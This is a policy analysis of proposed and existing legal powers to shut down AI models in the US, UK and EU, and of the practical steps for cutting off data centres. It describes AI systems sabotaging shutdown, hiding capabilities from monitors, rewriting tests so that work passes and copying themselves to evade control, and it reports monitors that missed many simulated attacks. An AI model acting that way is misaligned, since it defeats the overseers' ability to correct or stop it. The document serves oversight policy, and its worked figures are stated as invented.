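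Congress has not passed the bill. Unless it does so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text dated 13 July, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it runs such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others as an online service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

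The revenue condition is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that had trained a very capable model but not yet sold it would have no duties unless the Secretary changed the definition. For a company that already sells one covered model, several of the duties apply to any covered technology "of such covered entity", which could include models it has built but not released. The drafters should explicitly include unreleased models, because a developer normally runs a new model internally before anybody outside can use it.

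Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down altogether.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". Any of four events would qualify, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one
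- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

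Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so the figures of 10 deaths and $100 million restrict the power less than they seem to. The fourth kind is extremely broad. If a coding assistant cannot fix a faulty program and quietly rewrites the test so that the program passes, it has pursued a goal that nobody intended. On a literal reading, the Secretary could then issue an order, although no sensible official would shut down a model for that.

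The exception for testing, which is meant to let companies safely provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, causes a different problem. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, and OpenAI could argue that the whole event was part of structured testing. The better reading is that the exception ends once the model gets out, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's argument would have some basis.

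The emergency power also requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible risk is not enough. The bill deals with credible risks in the part on what companies must be technically able to do. When writing the rules for that part, the Secretary must consider graduated measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. They range from slowing the model down or cutting its computing power to disabling one capability, suspending the model, moving dependent work to a backup system and shutting the model down. A company could use these measures on its own initiative, but the text does not clearly allow the Secretary to order them before an incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm",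 which is a wider power than the emergency clause contains.

Concealment and sabotage by a model that is slipping out of control are warning signs that can come well before any deaths, and each counts as an incident in itself. But if a model does exactly what a malicious user asks, there may be no covered incident until the user has killed ten people or done $100 million in damage.

The June case was of this kind. The government feared that people could get round the safety controls on Anthropic's models, and neither side claimed that the models had resisted a shutdown or pursued goals of their own. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, although its sponsors present it as an answer to that case. If Congress wants the Secretary to act on a dangerous weakness before anybody exploits it, it will have to add a fifth kind of incident. The threshold should ideally be high,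 because researchers find ways round the controls of almost every model.

### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown.

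The emergency clause is less demanding than the German proportionality test. Under the clause, the order is judged against the incident, but the Secretary is not expressly required to choose the mildest measure that would work. An official could order a complete shutdown when suspending a few accounts would be enough, and justify it by the seriousness of the incident. The clause also does not mention the hospitals or businesses that rely on the model. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure only when writing the general rules.

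As soon as practicable after receiving the order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill does not set a standard of proof or a standard for the court's review. Judges would probably ask whether the decision was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, and they tend to defer to the government on national security.

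Two omissions are more serious than the missing standard. The order has no expiry date, so it could remain in place long after the danger had passed. Only the company may use the appeal procedure, so a hospital that had lost a system it depended on would have to find another way to bring its case to court.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could keep operating by paying about 15% of its revenue in penalties. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, which the company could not avoid by paying.

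The bill also excuses a "technical defect" that leads to a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but read literally, it would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency and took four weeks to repair. The reporting deadline is also lax, since companies would have 15 days to tell the Secretary about an incident, and by then an emergency order might be pointless.

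Other critics object to the switch itself. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it with a 1990s encryption chip that had a built-in way for the American government to read messages. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) predicts that the switch would lead to catastrophe. A required shutdown mechanism does give attackers a reason to try to capture it or forge a shutdown order. American air defence crews guard against forged orders by authenticating every order to shoot. The bill does not require similar authentication for shutdown orders, although the Secretary could presumably add it by rule.

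### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the letter required it to suspend access to its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, including American customers, although the order did not require this. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

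The letter cited national security. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

Both analyses conclude that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department normally controls exports through published rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country,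 which would explain why the order covered foreigners in America.

How well this law fits depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

1. **The model's weights.** These are the clearest example of technology that can be exported. But when people use a model online, the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees. Some of those employees might be the very people needed to fix the weakness.
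2. **Dangerous output.** The export rules cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could include software for cyberattacks. Instructions that a model writes for an attacker arguably qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, and a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them.
3. **Any access to the running model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order but has the weakest legal footing. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

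According to Just Security, the power to send such letters covers activities that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A tool for breaking into computers does not obviously fit that description. The order was therefore legally plausible at best, and no court ruled on it during the 18 days.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used the export order only after the company refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's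 GPT-5.5, had them too.

If Sacks was right, the government tried a milder measure first, and its order looks much more like a last resort. By Anthropic's account, the government stopped one company's models for a fault it tolerated in competitors' models. The end of the restrictions does not show who was right, since the government might have lifted them because Anthropic had fixed a serious weakness or because the weakness had never been serious.

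Rozenshtein's main complaint is that this was a "standardless export letter". No rule specified how dangerous a model had to be, what evidence the government needed or what the company had to do to get its models back. Officials therefore had no standard to guide them or to stop them from acting unfairly. There were grounds to suspect unfair treatment. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted the company a preliminary injunction, as O'Keefe recounts. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

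None of this proves that the order was a punishment, since a government can dislike a company and still be right about its product. But because the government published no reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it was a punishment, and a court would have struggled to. The export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, which leaves a company mainly with arguments that the order violates the Constitution or exceeds the government's authority under the statute.

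The AI Kill Switch Act would create a shutdown power with reporting duties and an appeal, but it would leave the export power unchanged. An official in a hurry, or one without a covered incident, could still send a letter under export law. If Congress wants the new procedure to restrain officials, it should also bar them from using export law to stop a model's general availability.

### Britain's amendment and its alternative

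In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under his clause, NC12 (*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*), regulations could have allowed the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Its supporters included Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

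The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
- that the use of an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not the system was acting by itself
- that the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life

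This trigger is better than the American one because it covers misuse as well as loss of control, and it lets the minister act on a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe happens. It still requires an existing compromise, so a jailbreak that nobody had yet used would not have been enough. The phrase "reasonable grounds" also gives a judge a definite standard to apply.

NC12 would have required the minister to report to Parliament within seven days, giving reasons, and to try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have had to set up secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Such preparation matters because an order can reach people who do not know how to act on it, as the vice president's did on 11 September 2001. The High Court could have cancelled requirements or ordered compensation. However, the clause linked the express right to apply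 to the court with the minister's enforcement powers, such as closing premises. A company that obeyed a shutdown direction would apparently have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

MPs debated NC12 along with many other proposals on 16 June, four days after the American order (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the order as evidence that foreign governments could disrupt British public services. The House voted down several other clauses, including a register of hostile states, by 258 votes to 151 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The bill then went to the House of Lords without NC12.

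Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that members of the Lords were calling for emergency powers of this kind. The government refused within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing a BBC report, gives the reason: blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build it elsewhere. Hale (2026) puts this more bluntly in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which refers to systems created in the United States.

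The argument is sound for a model that could attack Britain from abroad. It is much weaker if the model is running in a British data centre, or if a British water company has let it control the pumps, because a domestic order could then remove the immediate danger even if the same model kept running in California.

The government seems to accept this, because it has proposed a narrower power to direct the customer. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let the Secretary of State order providers of essential services to stop using, disable or remove a product from a supplier anywhere in the world. The minister would have to judge that the product could create a risk to national security, that the direction was necessary, and that its requirements were proportionate. The minister would normally consult the supplier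 and the customer first and give reasons, but could skip either step on national security grounds. The minister could also order the supplier and the customer to keep the matter secret.

Under this proposal, a minister could disconnect an AI system from every hospital and power station named in regulations. Nobody calls it an AI kill switch, and it would not stop ordinary users from using the model. It is the only shutdown proposal from the two countries that expressly requires both necessity and proportionality. Its weakness is that the minister need only "consider" these conditions met, which invites judges to ask whether the minister's view was reasonable instead of deciding for themselves whether the conditions were met.

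More general powers remain uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement on 12 October, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm and said the government was considering how the bill could better protect against loss of control, but he did not announce a shutdown power. An amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such powers would help a minister establish whether a danger was real, but somebody would still need the authority to act on the findings.

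### Anthropic's draft, California and the EU

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high threshold after what had happened in June. But days before the Commerce letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found to pose "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism.

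"Imminent catastrophic" is a much harder test to meet than "unacceptable". The harder test would work for a model that was attacking the power grid, but perhaps not for one that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen, if the government did not know of anyone trying to make one. By the time officials could show that an attack was imminent, the attacker might already have what they needed from the model. A court could handle such cases better if the bill let it weigh how bad the harm would be against how likely and how imminent it was.

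Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, which matters most in California. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not let any official order a shutdown. California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 do not either, because they have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

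Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. A provider that fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

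Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) only if its evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for a recall, although a recall is more drastic. The EU's general principle of proportionality should fill this gap, since a court would be unlikely to accept a recall on weaker evidence than it would require for a software fix.

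Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. Providers can challenge its decision in the EU's courts, and the decision stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it. The procedure is well suited to a model with a persistent fault, but less so to one that is already copying itself to other computers, since a fine imposed months later would not stop the copying.

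| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Standard of proof | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | None stated | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 |
| Export order (US) | Commerce Department | National security concern about foreign access | None published | Very limited | In effect 12–30 June 2026; the export power remains |
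| Sobel's clause (UK) | Secretary of State | Compromised network posing a catastrophic risk | Reasonable grounds | High Court, plus a report to Parliament | Not in the bill that the Commons passed |
| Vendor directions (UK) | Secretary of State | A supplier's product could endanger national security | Minister considers the order necessary and proportionate | Judicial review | Government amendment, September 2026 |
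| Anthropic's draft (US) | Court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government must show the risk to the court | A judge decides beforehand | Unofficial draft, published October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Breach of the rules on models, or systemic risk | Necessary and appropriate | EU courts | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### Minister or judge

The main argument for letting a minister decide is speed. An AI agent that has broken into a hospital's computers can do more damage every minute, and may copy itself somewhere harder to reach. A minister can act on a phone call, has access to secret intelligence and answers to parliament for the result. Judges rarely know much about AI, and an application to them takes time to prepare even if they will hear it at night.

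The case for going to a judge first is that a shutdown is seldom as urgent as a hijacking. The German cabinet might have 15 minutes to decide about an airliner. In June, on Sacks's own account, the government had time to show Anthropic the problem, ask for a fix and receive a refusal. It could have used some of that time to apply to a court. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if somebody would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm, and the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, also think the courts are the realistic route if a company will not act voluntarily, although they stress that current proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown.

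Court review after a shutdown is a weaker safeguard than a check beforehand. Britain's Treasury issued its direction against Bank Mellat in October 2009, and the Supreme Court struck it down nearly four years later, in 2013. The judges also held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before issuing the direction. An AI company could lose most of its customers in far less time. In the June case, the government lifted the restrictions before an ordinary appeal could have finished, so a later court might have found no live dispute to decide.

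A third option is to let the minister act first but have a judge confirm the order soon afterwards. British law already does this for intercepting communications. A minister can issue an urgent warrant, but it lapses unless a judicial commissioner approves it by the end of the third working day.

The numbers in this rough comparison are invented. Suppose half of all alarms are real, and a mistaken shutdown costs customers $0.5 million an hour for 18 days unless a judge ends it sooner. A judge takes six hours to rule on an order beforehand or 48 hours to review it afterwards. In either case, the judge allows every justified order and rejects half of the mistaken ones. The table gives the average cost of an alarm at three levels of danger.

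| Who decides | Danger does $1m of harm an hour | $10m an hour | $50m an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minister, with no quick review | $108m | $108m | $108m |
| Judge first | $57m | $84m | $204m |
| Minister first, judge within 48 hours | $60m | $60m | $60m |

In this example, asking a judge first is best only if the danger does less than $2 million of harm an hour, or less than $6 million if the judge could decide in two hours. Above that threshold, it is better to let the minister act and have a judge review the order quickly. Letting the minister act without any review is never the cheapest choice, because undetected mistakes last so long. Different assumptions would change these thresholds, and a judge who sometimes blocked a justified order would weaken the case for both prior approval and later review.

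The comparison also assumes that every mistake is honest. A government may want to stop a model because it dislikes the owner, because a competitor has better connections, or because the company refuses to let the army use its product as the army wishes. A 48-hour shutdown may be enough for that purpose if it comes just before a share sale or a big contract. The government may not even need to issue the order, because a company has a strong reason to give a minister what they want if it knows the minister can switch off its main product. If the company gives in, the threat will never come before a judge.

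Prior approval is the best protection against this, because the government has to present evidence before the company loses anything. If a minister may act first, the law needs other safeguards. The order should expire after two or three days, and the minister should need a judge's approval to renew it. The company should receive the reasons immediately, and any secret evidence should go to the judge. The government should also have to explain whether other models have the same fault and, if so, why it has left them running, a duty that would have been the most useful of these safeguards in June.

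These safeguards would barely slow an honest minister. A government confident enough to shut down a model used by millions of people should be able to explain why to a judge within two days. If it cannot, the order should lapse, and the minister can apply again with better evidence.

Governments may also be too slow to act against a company that brings in investment or supplies the army. Requiring a judge's prior approval does not solve this, because judges cannot start a case themselves. Under the American bill in its present form, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and so could decline to even after a model had killed ten people. Requiring the government to publish its decision after a serious incident, whether or not it issues an order, would at least make inaction visible.

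## Cutting off data centres and the services that depend on them

The official who signs a shutdown order seldom has access to the machines, so the order depends on software developers, data centre staff, network companies or an electricity utility to carry it out. Any of them may be unable to do so, or may doubt that the law allows it.

In a Brown University paper of 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible steps in six levels, from the most precise to the bluntest. They consider only sites in the United States.

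| Rung | Step | Who takes it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
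| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control too |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | The many firms that carry its traffic | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the system is using computers abroad |

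Tests have already shown weaknesses in the first step, monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitors against 40 simulated attacks, in ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the monitors may do better against ordinary misbehaviour.

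An official would reach the sixth rung only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four possible reasons for that failure: the developer will not act, cannot act, has lost control of its own monitoring and passwords, or cannot get others to agree in time that the danger is real. A deceptive system could cause all four, and then they might occur together almost as often as any one of them occurs. If they were instead independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases.

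### Why the authors expect a court case

The Brown paper uses a fictional mid-sized firm to illustrate the problem. The firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model developer's licence sets terms for the firm but gives the developer no control over the agent. The firm would probably also earn too little to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act.

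That leaves the data centre's operator, who could switch off the right servers but whose paying customer insists that nothing is wrong. A court order would settle whether to switch them off and would presumably protect the operator if the customer sued. This is why Colgan and colleagues expect officials to need the courts, and regard cutting power from the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

The choice of a moderately dangerous system is deliberate. If civilisation were at stake, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Those obstacles matter most when the danger is serious but not serious enough for anyone to break the law.

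The court route is slow, and a shutdown works only if:

time to notice + time to get the order + time to carry it out < time the system needs to re-establish itself elsewhere

Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents may move too fast for this. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster shutdown of data centres a minor palliative, because people may not recognise a system's power until too late. That seems right for the fictional firm, which took weeks to notice anything. Getting a court order in one day instead of three would help only if the agent had not yet prepared to move, and better monitoring would gain far more time.

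### Finding the computers and cutting the power

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that nobody knows where the system is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that can run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends tracking the hardware and deciding beforehand which data centres need monitoring. These measures would help with large sites but could easily miss a few racks of servers in a shared building.

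Even when the right data centre is disconnected from the grid, its computers may keep running on backup power. When a power line failed in Virginia in July 2024, about 60 data centres switched to their own supplies almost simultaneously, removing some 1.5 gigawatts of demand from the grid. Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, describes the result as a near blackout. A year later, after a fire at a substation in Loudoun County, data centres there ran on backup power for several days.

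Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that US officials told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that residents would have enough power for air conditioning. A data centre can therefore keep running when it is taken off the grid. Some new sites may hardly use the grid. Owens and Bazilian (2026), in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, expect a meaningful share of new capacity to supply some or all of its own power by 2030.

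Cutting a data centre off from the grid may fail even the undemanding suitability step of the proportionality test, because backup generators with days of fuel would give a fast-moving system plenty of time to act. The order would also have to cover the generators, and someone would have to go inside to switch them off.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that American electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. A utility can normally disconnect a customer for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but not for running a dangerous program. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that cities keep a binding right to cut a data centre's power in an emergency. The proposal is aimed at heatwaves and protecting the supply to homes,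 so the clause would need a second trigger to cover a runaway model.

Cutting the power can also endanger other people. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single training campus can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and that its demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. Generators elsewhere have to adjust when that much demand disappears. Unless minutes matter, the utility should reduce the supply in steps agreed with the grid operator.

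Disconnecting the site from the internet avoids this problem but requires many private firms to act together. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to order this ill-suited, untested or both. One candidate is section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets the president close communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. A program that has escaped from a company's servers does not obviously amount to either.

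### Choosing the narrowest switch

Many measures are less drastic than shutting down a whole data centre. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis published on 12 November by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts them by the layer of technology they act on. Someone has technical control over each layer, though not necessarily the model's developer, and each layer allows both narrow and broad measures. For example, a company can block one network address or cut the connections among many, and in a data centre it can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

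Companies already sell some tools for precise shutdowns. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account.

Feldgoise and colleagues say officials should ask where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The American rule on drones sets much the same standard. In the fictional firm's case, the least disruptive measure would be to disconnect the firm's own servers. Closing the building would also shut down every other tenant's computers, perhaps including those of a hospital or a payroll company.

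The source of an incident may be hard to establish. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many doubted that they had the means to respond, and they wanted a detailed plan before any such crisis. The plan should at least list telephone numbers for the companies that own the servers, because an official who first has to find out which company owns a server will lose hours.

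People may also hesitate to use a switch that works. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws this lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A popular model's users and investors might apply similar pressure against shutting it down, though dismissing a person is not much like stopping a machine.

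According to Axios, OpenAI staff must now pause any agent that the company's monitoring flags as dangerous, unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a good rule for a company's internal agents, because a mistaken pause does little harm and the company can reverse it. It would be a poor rule for a model that hospitals rely on, because if nine alarms in ten were false, each one that staff could not clear in time would disrupt patients' care.

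### Measures with global reach

All these measures assume that somebody knows where the system is. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against a system that has spread around the world and threatens people on a vast scale. It finds none of them reliable.

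The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude, which could damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer doubts it would destroy the intended targets. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The strongest part of each pulse would cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would also wreck power grids that people need to respond, and people may need those grids more than the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

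Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the network has no central switch. The United States would need the cooperation of backbone companies in many countries, or of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the system for looking up internet addresses. Nine of the 12 are American, but stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need lookups. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and the people trying to remove it would have to work without the internet.

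The third idea is to release specialised AI programs. One kind would use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and another would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work, partly because the programs sent to delete the rogue system could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But they do not exist yet. Tight human control might also leave them too weak to defeat the rogue system, while loose control could create a second one.

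Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a crisis. Vermeer also notes that where specific targets are known, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. Because the alternatives are so much worse, there is a strong reason to make the local measures work.

### A model that serves hospitals and a power grid

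A successful shutdown also stops everything useful that the model was doing. Suppose a model helps 200 hospitals check drug doses and spot patients whose condition is getting worse, and helps a regional grid operator schedule power stations. It then conceals some of its actions from its monitors, and nobody knows why. The grid use is realistic, since CSIS's *AI for the Grid* says AI is increasingly likely to transform how electricity grids are run.

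The following numbers are invented. If the model stops without warning, each hospital has 0.0015 extra expected deaths an hour until its staff have reorganised their work, or 0.3 an hour across all 200 hospitals. Scheduling power stations by hand creates a 0.2% chance each hour of a blackout that would kill 50 people, which adds 0.1 expected deaths an hour. Reorganising takes ten hours, so an immediate shutdown causes 0.4 × 10 = 4 expected deaths.

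A staged withdrawal moves the services off the model one at a time over the same ten hours. With warning and extra staff, the disruption causes only 0.1 deaths an hour, or 1 in total. But the model is still running, so let D be the expected deaths an hour from the model if nobody restricts it. Slowing it down and cutting its general internet access halves this rate at once, and the rest falls steadily to zero as the services move off it. The rate averages a quarter of D, which adds 2.5 × D expected deaths over the ten hours.

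A backup, such as an older model from another supplier, takes an hour to start and is slightly worse than the original, with 0.05 expected deaths an hour. The operator can keep the restricted model running while the backup starts, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 × D expected deaths, or shut the model down at once and manage without either for an hour, for a total of 0.4 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.85.

| Expected deaths over ten hours | D = 0.2 | D = 2 | D = 10 |
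|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate shutdown, no backup | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Staged withdrawal, no backup | 1.5 | 6 | 26 |
| Start the backup, then shut down | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Shut down, then start the backup | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

D includes the chance of a false alarm, so a value of 2 could mean a 20% chance that the model is killing ten people an hour. Having a backup matters more than the choice between a fast and a slow shutdown. Without a backup, a staged withdrawal is better only if D is below 1.2. With one, shutting the model down first is better whenever D is above 0.7, and doing so causes little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

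Treating the two services differently can also reduce deaths. Suppose there is no backup, D is 2, and four-fifths of the danger comes through the model's connection to the grid. Cutting that connection at once causes 1 death. Withdrawing the model from the hospitals in stages adds 0.75 deaths from disruption and 1 from the remaining danger. The total of 2.75 is lower than the total for either shutting everything down immediately or withdrawing everything in stages.

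German judges would probably weigh leaving the hospital connected only at the last step of the proportionality test, because the connection leaves some danger in place. But if a working backup exists, shutting the model down without starting the backup fails the necessity test, because a shutdown with the backup running does less harm and removes just as much danger.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) proposes similar limits for cases where the American government cuts off an ally's access to AI. Under this proposal, the government should first try throttling or a supervised handover, keep the measure as narrow as possible, and leave systems behind essential public services such as health care running even in a full cut-off. The June order against Anthropic met none of these conditions, and the company called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign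 access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The exemption for health care makes sense in a dispute over sanctions or smuggled technology, where the model is working properly. If the model may be out of control, the exemption would keep it connected to the people least able to withstand the harm it could do. The hospital's service should continue, but it could run on a different model.

Hospitals can do part of this themselves. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some companies already have contracts with suppliers that let them stop an AI product. She also advises companies to decide beforehand when to slow it down and when to turn it off. A hospital that can disconnect itself is protected even when nobody can stop the model elsewhere. A health ministry could require hospitals to be able to disconnect and to practise working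 without the model every year.

### Patients, passengers and people under debris

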